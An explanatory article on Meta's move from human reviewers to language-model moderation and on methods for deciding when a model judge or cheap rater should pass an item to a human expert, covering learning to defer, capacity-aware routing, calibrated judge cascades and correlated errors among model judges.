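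In its response, Meta promised to clear the backlog of listed users' posts and, where possible, to separate people listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons. It also said it would explore letting more reviewers consider context, if it could first show that quality would not decline. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly or to let users apply for protection, arguing that both would help people who wanted to attack or manipulate the system. It said business considerations "will always be inherent" to its activities.

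Meta also agreed to study reversal rates to find where fewer reviews would be enough, but not to let them influence decisions on new posts, since that could presume a violation before anyone had reviewed the post. This distinction seems sensible because past rates can show where a reviewer's time is likely to change the result without determining what the result should be.

### Language models on the frontline

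Meta is replacing many of its frontline reviewers with language models. The Financial Times reported the scale of the change in June 2026, citing four people familiar with the plans, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) (roughly, "Meta reportedly replaces human reviewers with AI, and large models already handle 50% of requests"). The site dates the replacement to 2026, whereas The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. Models are to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

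The newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and cites quality instead. In its March announcement, Meta (2026) said that its new systems had found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, and had stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Meta considers them well suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics. It planned to deploy each system only once that system consistently outperformed current methods, and to rely less on outside contractors.

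Meta is leaving it to experts to design, train, oversee and evaluate the systems and to make "the most complex, high‑impact decisions". Its examples are appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Reserving such decisions for experts makes sense when a mistake would be serious and someone has already identified the case as important. It would not have helped with the Knin video, because no frontline reviewer recognised it as complex.

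Later tests, which Meta described in a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, showed the systems making 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people on average while finding 10 per cent more violations. An average can hide a decline on difficult posts. Some invented figures for 10,000 decisions show how:

| | Posts | Reviewers' errors | Model's errors |
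|---|---|---|---|
| Wording settles the case | 9,800 | 294 | 208 |
| Context settles the case | 200 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 354 | 308 |

The model makes 13 per cent fewer errors overall but two-thirds more where context matters. The result also depends on who supplies the reference labels. If frontline reviewers following the letter of the rules had supplied them, a model that approved the Knin cartoon would have been marked correct.

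Models could nevertheless weaken Meta's old reason for keeping context from frontline reviewers, which was that large groups of people apply flexible rules unevenly. A single model might apply them more consistently and could draw on knowledge of Croatian history each time. Meta says its systems can learn regional code words and the habits of small subcultures. But if a model misreads a reference, it may repeat the mistake on every similar post, much as the image bank did in Colombia. A second model may not catch the mistake, since models often share errors.

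Meta's employees describe worse results than its tests show. They told The Guardian in November 2026 that the systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts they shouldn't have. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper's account of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. These impressions come from a few insiders during mass layoffs and don't establish an error rate, but they concern the kinds of posts for which an average is least informative.

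According to 凤凰网科技, people still usually handle appeals. As models take over first decisions, appeals become a more important way for a person to catch wrongful removals. One employee told The Guardian that users with complicated cases now found it much harder to reach anyone who could help, even if they knew someone at Meta.

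## Learning to defer: a rule trained to predict where the expert helps

Meta's frontline reviewers could escalate a post when they doubted their own decision. C. K. Chow formalised the same idea in 1957 for machines that recognise characters. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting a character and the resulting trade-off, in which a machine misreads fewer characters if it rejects more.

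In this "reject option", every mistake carries a loss of 1 and every rejection a fixed loss of c. The machine should reject an item when its chance of being wrong exceeds c, that is, when its confidence is below 1 − c. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives the general rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. With c = 0.2, a model judge would approve an answer it is 85 per cent sure is sound, but would hand the answer to an expert if it were only 75 per cent sure.

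*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A laboratory could, for example, require more confidence to accept the label "sound" than to accept "faulty".

The other weakness, which better probabilities would not fix, is that the penalty for rejecting is the same for every item. Someone still has to judge a rejected item, and that person may be no better at it than the model. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) gives the example of a model that often misses melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, the model would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor misses them even more often, the model should keep them despite its low confidence.

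### Counting the expert's mistakes

Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed cost with the loss from the expert's own answer:

total loss = sum over items of [(1 − s) × loss of the model's answer + s × loss of the expert's answer]

Here, s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. They called training on this loss "learning to defer" and proved that the reject option is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same on every item.

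Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, used a version that simply counts mistakes. A classifier h gives an answer for item x, and a "rejector" r decides whether that answer stands (r = 0) or the expert's answer m replaces it (r = 1). If y is the truth, the loss is

L(h, r) = P(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0) + P(m ≠ y and r(x) = 1)

The best classifier picks the most probable class, and the best rejector defers when

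P(m = y | x) ≥ the highest of the probabilities P(y = k | x) over the classes k

The system should defer when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's highest class probability. A model judge that is 75 per cent sure should keep an item if physicians judge 70 per cent of such items correctly, and escalate it if they judge 90 per cent correctly. If asking the expert costs a fee, the expert's advantage has to exceed that fee.

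### One classifier with an added "defer" class

A computer can't easily train a model on a raw count of mistakes, because most small adjustments to the model leave the count unchanged. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by giving the classifier one more class, "defer". For each item the model divides a total of 1 among the ordinary classes and "defer", and the largest share wins. If p(y) is the share for the true class, the loss on one training example is

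loss = −log p(y) − [m = y] × log p(defer)

The bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The first term pushes the model towards the correct answer on every example. The second pushes it towards deferring, but only on examples the expert got right.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the answers in a group are faulty and that the expert judges 90 per cent of the group correctly. The loss is lowest when the shares for "faulty", "sound" and "defer" are in the proportions 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9, which gives 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. "Defer" has the largest share, so the model defers to the expert. If the expert were right only 60 per cent of the time, the shares would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model would answer "faulty" itself. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss leads to the optimal rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Training both parts together also lets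 a limited classifier concentrate on items that the expert gets wrong.

Their 2020 experiments are mainly of historical interest now. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they simulated experts who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. The main competing method trained one model to classify the image and another to predict whether the expert would be right, then followed whichever was more confident. The added-class method beat it by about one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, the lead grew to 7.8 points (70.1 against 62.3 per cent).

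A further test used labels that real crowd workers had given the same photographs. The combined system was right on 96.3 per cent of images, against 95.1 per cent for the two-model method and 95.2 per cent for an average annotator alone. But it deferred 48 per cent of the images, while the two-model method deferred 21 per cent, so some of the improvement may have come from using more human labour. A laboratory with fixed capacity needs to compare methods at the same number of escalations.

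Routing can also increase bias. In a test on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The gap between the two groups in the rate of harmless tweets wrongly flagged was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.45 for the two-model system that combined them, so checking each rater separately would not have revealed the increase.

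Later researchers found weaknesses in the added "defer" class. In principle, dividing its share of the probability by the remainder gives the expert's reliability, so a share of 0.47 gives 0.47/0.53, or roughly 0.9. But the model can give "defer" a share of 0.6, which would mean that the expert is right 150 per cent of the time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that traced unreliable probabilities to this loss. Such errors matter most when capacity is short and the probabilities are used to rank items.

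Minimising the 2020 loss may not find a combination that never errs, even if the available models include one. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) offer replacement losses with stronger theoretical guarantees. Some of these are for a classifier that is already trained, which is usually the case when a laboratory has a model judge and needs only a routing rule.

Learning to defer can also make the classifier itself less accurate. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) tested several methods on forest-cover data, with five other models as the experts. Every method with added classes made the classifier less accurate than it was alone, and one method deferred everything. A version that decoupled the classifier from the deferral decision raised the classifier's accuracy from 92.9 to 94.1 per cent. Alves and colleagues also prefer separate training, because a classifier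 that has learned to neglect the expert's items handles them poorly when the expert is unavailable.

### Low confidence against expert gain

Three invented items show how the order of escalation changes when a laboratory considers the expert as well as the cheap rater:

| Item | Cheap rater is right | Expert is right | Harm of an error | Expert gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% | 1 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
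| B | 70% | 97% | 1 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 |
| C | 90% | 99% | 10 | 0.09 × 10 = 0.90 |

A rule that escalates the least confident ratings first picks A, then B, then C. A rule that ranks items by expert gain picks C, then B, then A. Without the expert, the expected harm from the three items is 0.45 + 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.75. If the expert has time for only one item, judging A lowers the total to 1.70, while judging C lowers it to 0.85. With time for two, the total falls to 1.43 under the low-confidence rule and 0.58 under the expert-gain rule.

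Mozannar and Sontag's basic rule would escalate all three, because the expert is better at each. Ranking by the expert's lead in accuracy would put B first, because it ignores harm. To put C first, someone has to estimate the harm, but a rough estimate is enough, because C stays ahead of B as long as an error on C does more than three times as much harm as an error on B.

### A price for the expert's time

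Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, worked out the best rule for assigning items when each rater can take only a set share of them. Each item goes to the rater with the highest expected accuracy minus a shadow price, which nobody pays and which only reflects how scarce that rater's time is. With one generalist and one expert, the expert gets the items where their expected advantage in accuracy exceeds a single threshold.

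The same idea works with harm-weighted gains. In the example, any threshold between 0.27 and 0.90 sends only C to the expert, and any threshold between 0.05 and 0.27 sends C and B. A laboratory can raise the threshold until the escalations fit the expert hours it has.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm sends an item to the expert when the expert's predicted advantage over the generalist exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises after each escalation and falls while the generalist handles the work. Because each rater must receive exactly the planned share of items, the threshold can fall below zero, and an expert with spare time then gets items even where the generalist is better. A laboratory that treats the expert's capacity as a maximum should keep the threshold at zero or above.

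In one test, an algorithm divided 2,000 medical images from a third hospital equally between two classifiers, each trained at a different hospital. It learned each classifier's strengths as it went and had an error rate of about 23 per cent, lower than with random assignment. An optimistic benchmark, with advance access to all the test data and no capacity limits, reached 16 per cent. On a different dataset, assigning items in batches of 100 gave slightly better results than assigning them one at a time. Much larger batches did worse because the algorithm had to wait longer for feedback. AI laboratories often evaluate outputs in batches already, so assigning them in batches would require little change.

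Some laboratories also need to limit how many answers each expert takes. Suppose a cardiologist and a family doctor can take one answer each. The cardiologist would judge the first answer correctly 98 per cent of the time, and the family doctor 95 per cent. On the second answer, the cardiologist would be right 96 per cent of the time and the family doctor 70 per cent. If the first answer goes to the cardiologist because she is more accurate on it, the family doctor gets the second, and the expected number of correct judgements is 1.68 out of two, compared with 1.91 if they swap.

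Alves and colleagues' method searches for the best overall assignment of this kind. One model estimates each expert's chance of being right on each case, and an optimiser assigns the cases without exceeding anyone's limits. Only the optimiser uses the limits, so a manager can change them when someone is ill without retraining anything. In simulated fraud detection with nine analysts, where missed fraud and false alarms had different costs, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 per cent.

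Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, also ask an expert only when the expected reduction in error exceeds the fee, but they correct the expert's answer before using it. If a physician always scores one point too low, for example, adding a point makes every score correct. A similar correction might have worked on the scores from Zhou Yan's team, whose raters avoided giving full marks. On four sets of test data, the method cost less than seven alternatives that used the experts' answers unchanged. However, it receives the correct answer after every item, including those it did not escalate, and an AI laboratory rarely has that information.

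### Queues behind a busy expert

A share of the workload doesn't account for escalations arriving faster than experts can handle them. Meta's reviewers had this problem when posts expired before anyone looked at them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue to the deferral problem, so that each escalation also delays the ones behind it.

In their main tests, a wrong answer cost 1 and an expert review cost 0.25. Every item in the queue cost another 0.03 per time step, and the experts had a 35 per cent chance of finishing one at each step. If reviews were immediate, the best rule would escalate any answer with less than a 75 per cent chance of being right. With the queue, the cut-off is never higher than

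1 − (0.25 + 0.65 × 0.03 / 0.35) ≈ 0.69

and it falls further as the queue grows. An answer that deserves an expert's attention on a quiet morning may have to stand on a busy afternoon.

The system also had to learn how reliable the language model was. It measured confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. On MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two small Qwen models was right 79 per cent of the time and the smaller one 68 per cent. A rule that treated the share of answers in agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learned rule. The same approach worked fairly well on two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative.

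The model's answers could be checked only on escalated items, and only after the expert reached them. If the first few answers at some confidence level are correct by chance, a system that uses a simple average can end up accepting all later ones. Any errors among those then go undetected, which is the same verification bias that smear laboratories face. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until there is enough evidence. They assume that the experts are always right, so their rule can't identify an item like A, where the expert barely helps.

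### Experts whose accuracy changes

An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which their specificity fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. A rule trained on their average specificity would escalate too few cases in the early morning and too many in the late morning.

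Mou and colleagues gave the deferral rule information about time and the expert's recent results. On CIFAR-10, with simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators, this raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a fixed rule. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day, the average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836. AUROC measures how well scores separate patients with a finding from those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The X-ray gain is probably overstated, because the researchers exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make differences between methods visible.

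Most of the improvement came from knowing the expert's usual pattern. In the photograph test, withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers made the result at most 0.36 points worse. A laboratory could therefore get much of the benefit by scheduling fewer items for its experts at hours when they tend to do worse. Feedback helped more when an expert departed from the usual pattern. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers pools in which both the available experts and their areas of strength change, but its tests of those changes used three synthetic experts.

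In Mou and colleagues' simulations, the expert's accuracy declined with time, whatever the workload. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead made accuracy depend on how many items the expert had already judged, so each escalation affects the quality of later ones. Their simulated expert improved during a short warm-up and then declined. On photographs in 100 classes, the expert's accuracy peaked at 80 to 100 per cent and then fell towards 40 to 50 per cent. A tired expert could therefore be less accurate than the cheap rater, here a classifier that was right 65 per cent of the time.

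Their rule accounts for the workload so far and plans for the rest of the session. It beat fixed rules at every division of work between the expert and the classifier. The smear laboratories' limit of 100 slides a day serves the same purpose more crudely, but it doesn't require estimating a fatigue curve. Zhang and colleagues' curves include no recovery during a session, so they can't show whether a break would help more than a better routing rule.

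### The records a learned rule needs

A learned rule needs past judgements by the same experts, or at least similar ones, on items like those it will route. Each record must include the expert's judgement, the correct answer and the information about the item that will be available to the router. For CoDoC, the deferral rule for mammograms, the correct answers came from biopsies and later diagnoses.

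For an AI model's medical answers, the only available truth is often the physician's verdict. If the laboratory uses that verdict as the reference label, the physician is right by definition on every item, and Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer then reduces to the reject option. In the earlier example, the gains would appear to be 0.45 for A, 0.30 for B and 1.00 for C, so A would move ahead of B even though the expert can barely help with A. To avoid this, the laboratory needs some items with a better reference label than one physician's opinion, such as a panel's verdict.

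Estimating an expert's accuracy can take many judgements. If an expert judges about 60 per cent of items like A correctly, an estimate from 400 judgements has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The expert's five-point lead over the cheap rater would be barely detectable. At 20 minutes each, those judgements take 133 hours, and they cover only one expert on one kind of item.

Several methods need fewer recorded expert judgements. Alves and colleagues fit a single model for the whole team, which requires only one expert's judgement per item. Mozannar and Sontag used annotators' labels on 5,000 photographs to predict where an annotator would err on another 50,000. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a handful of past decisions per expert to generate the missing labels, though its ten experts were synthetic. All of these methods rely on new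 items resembling the old ones.

A new model breaks that assumption if it makes different kinds of mistakes, and a new field may have no past judgements. Wu and colleagues' algorithm can start without records, but it needs prompt feedback and makes worse assignments while it learns. Records of old escalations have verification bias, so judgements from an audit sample are more useful.

### How far results from synthetic experts carry over

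Most of these results come from simulated experts, and the size of the improvement depends on those simulations. The optimal rule and the shadow price follow mathematically for any expert whose accuracy the laboratory can estimate.

Alves and colleagues criticise the common practice of simulating experts whose accuracy is the same on every item or depends on a single feature, such as the class of an image. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, and in most of Mou and colleagues', the expert's chance of being right depended on workload or time but not on the item's difficulty. Such an expert judges a blurred rash as well as a clear one, whereas real dermatologists do worse on blurred photographs. These simulations therefore probably overstate what a laboratory gains by escalating the items that are hardest for its classifier.

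Mou and colleagues checked this by replaying the annotators' real answers. The simulated gains of 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points became 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8. These results are encouraging, but there were only 200 answers per annotator, and the smallest gain could be chance. The annotators were also crowd workers labelling pictures of cats and lorries, which is very different from physicians judging treatment advice.

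A replay also can't show how experts respond to the routing, because their answers were recorded before it. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave radiologists a queue in which half the women had cancer, false alarms rose sharply. None of the deferral studies here had working professionals judge items the rule had chosen for them. A laboratory could run that test by splitting its items at random, routing one half by low confidence and the other by predicted gain, and giving each half the same number of expert hours. Audit samples would then show which rule left fewer harmful errors.

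## Chains of model judges that pass uncertain cases upward

The learned rules above need records of how experts judged similar items, which many laboratories don't have. A cascade can start with fewer records. A cheap model judge rates every item, and its rating is accepted if it is confident enough. Otherwise a stronger, more expensive model rates the item, and a person rates it if that model is also too uncertain. Researchers call this cascaded annotation, and it amounts to applying Chow's reject option several times in sequence. Suppose the cheap judge settles 70 per cent of 10,000 medical answers and the stronger one settles 80 per cent of the remaining 3,000. People then rate 600 answers, which takes 200 hours at 20 minutes each, compared with 3,333 hours to rate all 10,000.

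This only works if the judges are usually right when they are confident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set the thresholds so that accepted ratings agree with people at a chosen rate:

P(judge agrees with people, given that it accepts the item) ≥ 1 − α

The laboratory chooses α, the disagreement it will tolerate, and δ, the chance it will accept that the promise fails.

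### Confidence from simulated annotators

The judges in this method compare two answers and pick the better one. The most obvious measure of a judge's confidence, the probability it gives its own choice, was far too high. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the gap was 37 points. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number worked no better.

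Jung and colleagues instead showed the judge five choices made by one real annotator and asked it to predict that annotator's choice on the new pair. They repeated this with examples from four other annotators and averaged the probabilities. If four simulated annotators each give answer A a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.3, the judge picks A with 0.78 confidence. This method cut the gap to 10 points for GPT-4 and 8 for Mistral-7B.

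When the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, GPT-4's gap on AlpacaEval still fell to 11 points, so most of the improvement there seems to come from asking five times with varied examples rather than from simulating the annotators. Real choices helped more on a set of summaries, where the gap was 8 points with random choices and 4 with real ones.

### Setting the threshold

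The laboratory also needs a calibration set of items that people have already judged, usually 500 in these tests. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step, each time counting how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above it. Because the calibration set is a sample, the method uses an upper limit on the true disagreement rate instead of the observed rate. With δ at 10 per cent, the limit is the highest true rate that would produce so few disagreements at least 10 per cent of the time.

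Some invented figures for a single judge show the procedure, with a target of at most 15 per cent disagreement:

| Confidence threshold | Items above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 6 | 6% | 10% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 39 | 13% | 16% |

The laboratory uses 0.85. At 0.75 the observed rate is still below 15 per cent, but the sample is too small to rule out a higher true rate.

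In a cascade, each later judge gets its threshold in the same way, from the calibration items that the earlier judges did not accept. The cascade divides δ, the total allowed probability of failure, among its judges. With three judges and a δ of 10 per cent, each threshold may fail with a probability of 3.3 per cent, which keeps the chance of any failure to at most 10 per cent.

The procedure assumes that disagreement falls as confidence rises. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), this assumption breaks down as the number of candidate answers grows beyond two. In the proposed fix, the judge first draws up a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer, then chooses from it or abstains.

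### Coverage and cost

Jung and colleagues' main cascade ran from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. All three models are obsolete, so the proportions matter more than the absolute scores. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 78 per cent of the time. With a target of 85 per cent agreement, the cascade rated 63 per cent of the pairs, and GPT-4 supplied fewer than a fifth of those ratings. The cascade met its target in 91 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the data, about as often as the design requires. It still met its target reliably when the calibration and test pairs came from different chatbots, but rated only 55 per cent of the pairs.

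With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 43 per cent less in OpenAI fees than calling GPT-4 five times, but 2.8 times as much as calling it once. With one simulated annotator, it cost about two-thirds as much as a single GPT-4 call per pair, and coverage fell only from 63 to 61 per cent. With a lower target of 80 per cent, the single-annotator version covered 78 per cent of pairs at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-4.

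In all these tests, the cascade ended by abstaining rather than passing the case to a person. Jung and colleagues introduce their method with the example of evaluating a million pairs. At 63 per cent coverage, about 370,000 of them would go unrated, and paying Mercor experts their average rate to spend 20 minutes on each would cost nearly $12 million.

Many of the pairs that the cascade declines to judge would also be hard for people. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements per pair, an average of 90 per cent of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs the cascade accepted, compared with 82 per cent on pairs it declined. A model judge's uncertainty partly reflects differences in taste, so experts may add little on these pairs.

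### Whose agreement the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers agreement with the people who labelled the calibration set, who on Chatbot Arena were ordinary users. If a laboratory uses labels from generalist raters, it gets a guarantee of agreement with generalist raters. Suppose they prefer an answer that recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin because it is clearly written. A judge that also prefers that answer then counts as correct, which may lower the threshold.

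In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowd workers' verdicts with experts' on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons that were each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of these and named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent. A judge that matched the crowd perfectly on these items would therefore still differ from the experts on almost a quarter of them. All three open models that Jha tested as judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

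These experts disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons, so they are not a firm standard either. Switching groups did not change the ranking of the six models in the data, but Jha estimates that with ten models in the same range of scores, it would change at least one position 86 per cent of the time.

The guarantee also covers only the average over all the ratings the judges accept. Suppose they accept 1,000 ratings with a limit of 15 per cent disagreement. If they disagree with people on 114 of 950 everyday answers and 30 of 50 medical ones, the overall rate is 14.4 per cent, so the cascade meets its target even though it disagrees with people on most of the medical answers.

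The mathematics also works with expert labels. Physicians could label a calibration set of 500 medical comparisons in about 167 hours, at 20 minutes each. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) builds a similar guarantee around expert labels. Experts first label a random sample, which shows how many errors the cheap labels contain at each level of uncertainty. They then label every item whose uncertainty is above a threshold, chosen to keep the error rate of the whole dataset below a limit with high probability.

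Candès and colleagues point out that sending the least confident answers to experts first can waste expert labels when confidence is misleading. If a model were confident but always wrong about drug interactions, and unsure but always right about skin creams, experts would have to label every skin cream answer before reaching the first drug interaction. They propose using some expert labels to correct the model's confidence separately for each group of items. A laboratory could do this by medical specialty, provided it knows which groups to separate.

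### HyPER: choosing a mix of human and model labels

A laboratory that collects training labels may care less about each rating than about what a model learns from all of them. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents HyPER, a router that assigns each comparison of answers to either people or a language model. The goal is to train a better reward model, which learns from these comparisons to score answers.

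The researchers created MultiPref for this work and added GPT-4's judgements to the human ones. *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post about the project (Miranda, 2024), describes the steps. The team trained reward models on different mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels and scored them on RewardBench, a standard test. They then fitted a regression to predict the score from the kinds of items sent to people, such as how many had long prompts or two very similar answers. HyPER uses this regression to pick the mixture with the highest predicted score from many candidates, without training a reward model on each.

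Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures scored 7 to 13 per cent better on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only model labels. The gain was 2 to 3 per cent on other benchmarks, where the reward model picked the best of several answers. On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37 per cent human labels gave better results than human labels alone and cost less.

Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests this may be because simple prompts don't need a person, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model. Expert gain would predict this pattern.

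However, HyPER only chose between human and model labels, not between crowd workers and experts. A very complex question about chemotherapy may be too hard for most annotators but routine for an oncologist, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that experts also help most on moderately complex questions. HyPER also optimises a benchmark score, which doesn't favour sending a dangerous label to a person if that label has no effect on the score.

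### Disagreement, and a misconception that three raters share

Disagreement between cheap raters is another common trigger for escalation, and it requires no confidence scores. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides data on how well it might work. Nine models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people.

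The models disagreed on 681 pairs, and their majority verdict was wrong on about 251 of those. They were unanimous on the other 319 and wrong on about 29. Escalating every disagreement would therefore have reached nine-tenths of the wrong verdicts and missed the remaining 29 or so, but it would have required escalating two-thirds of the items. If the models had erred independently, Kohli would have expected no unanimous errors.

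*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that human annotators also disagreed often, on about 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs. Escalating all of these pairs would send experts around 4,000 items, many of which are probably matters of taste.

Escalation misses errors that all the cheap raters make, as with the Knin cartoon. Suppose a user asks how to stop a nosebleed, and the chatbot recommends tilting the head back. Many people learned this as children, but it can send blood down the throat, and the usual advice is to lean forward and pinch the nose. If three generalist raters all learned the old advice, they approve the answer and nobody escalates it.

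The effect on a whole batch can be large. Take 100 faulty first-aid answers and two teams of three raters, in which each rater misses 30 of the 100. In the first team, the raters err independently. In the second, all three miss the same 20 answers because of shared misconceptions, and each independently misses one in eight of the other 80:

| | Independent errors | Shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
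| All three catch the fault | 34 | 54 |
| Raters disagree, so an expert sees it | 63 | 26 |
| All three pass the answer | 3 | 20 |

The individual raters are equally accurate in both teams, but the second team lets through about seven times as many faults. Its raters agree on 74 of these answers, compared with 37 for the first team, so a laboratory that selected raters for agreement would choose the wrong team. If the second team had also labelled a calibration set, the same misconceptions would count as correct answers in it. An audit sample checked by someone with first-aid training would reveal the problem.

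### How many independent votes a panel contains

Kohli measured such shared errors with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The nine judges had a correlation of ρ = 0.39, so together they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth at most 1 / 0.39 ≈ 2.6. Having the models reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4 to 6 votes on the same kinds of task, but that estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it would not detect a group who share a misconception.

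More accurate judges still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The judges were right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent ones. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. When such judges agree, they are usually right, but a laboratory learns little about the remaining errors by asking a second or third judge.

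Using judges from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as models from one provider. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a clearer benefit on product data, with a correlation of 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them, but its 21 judge configurations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues made their panel more independent by mixing strong and weak models. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. The three frontier judges from different companies were still more accurate on their own, at 93.3 per cent.

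A low average correlation can also be misleading. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels to create errors concentrated among judges that favoured an answer because of its position. The majority's decisions became less reliable, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent.

Confident errors matter most in a cascade because they never reach the next judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a cheap judge called Jev Choice. Three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96 to 97 per cent of their verdicts on these items. A few of the "errors" may be mistakes in the reference labels, but if most are real, sending more cases to another model would correct almost none of them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites closely related work in which a cascade starting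 with this judge saved money but barely beat the best single judge.

### Which judge to ask next

Extra judges often repeat earlier ratings, so a laboratory needs a rule for when to stop adding them. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use a small labelled set to sort candidate judges by what each adds to those already chosen. A "copy" adds nothing, so the laboratory drops it. A "complement" improves ratings in general and joins the panel. A "specialist" helps only on certain items and rates only those, as when a safety judge rates prompts that a classifier has flagged. The laboratory stops adding judges when no candidate reduces the prediction error by more than a set amount.

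On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can recognise the answer that actually follows the instructions, this approach was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a simple panel of all seven judges. It used 3.5 judges per item on average. Training a model to combine all seven outputs gave slightly smaller errors but required twice as many judges on average. On a set of ordinary chatbot comparisons, the rule stopped after one judge because the others added nothing useful. Like Jung and colleagues' cascade, this method is limited by its labelled set. If generalists provide the labels, a judge that has learned from physicians may look worthless.

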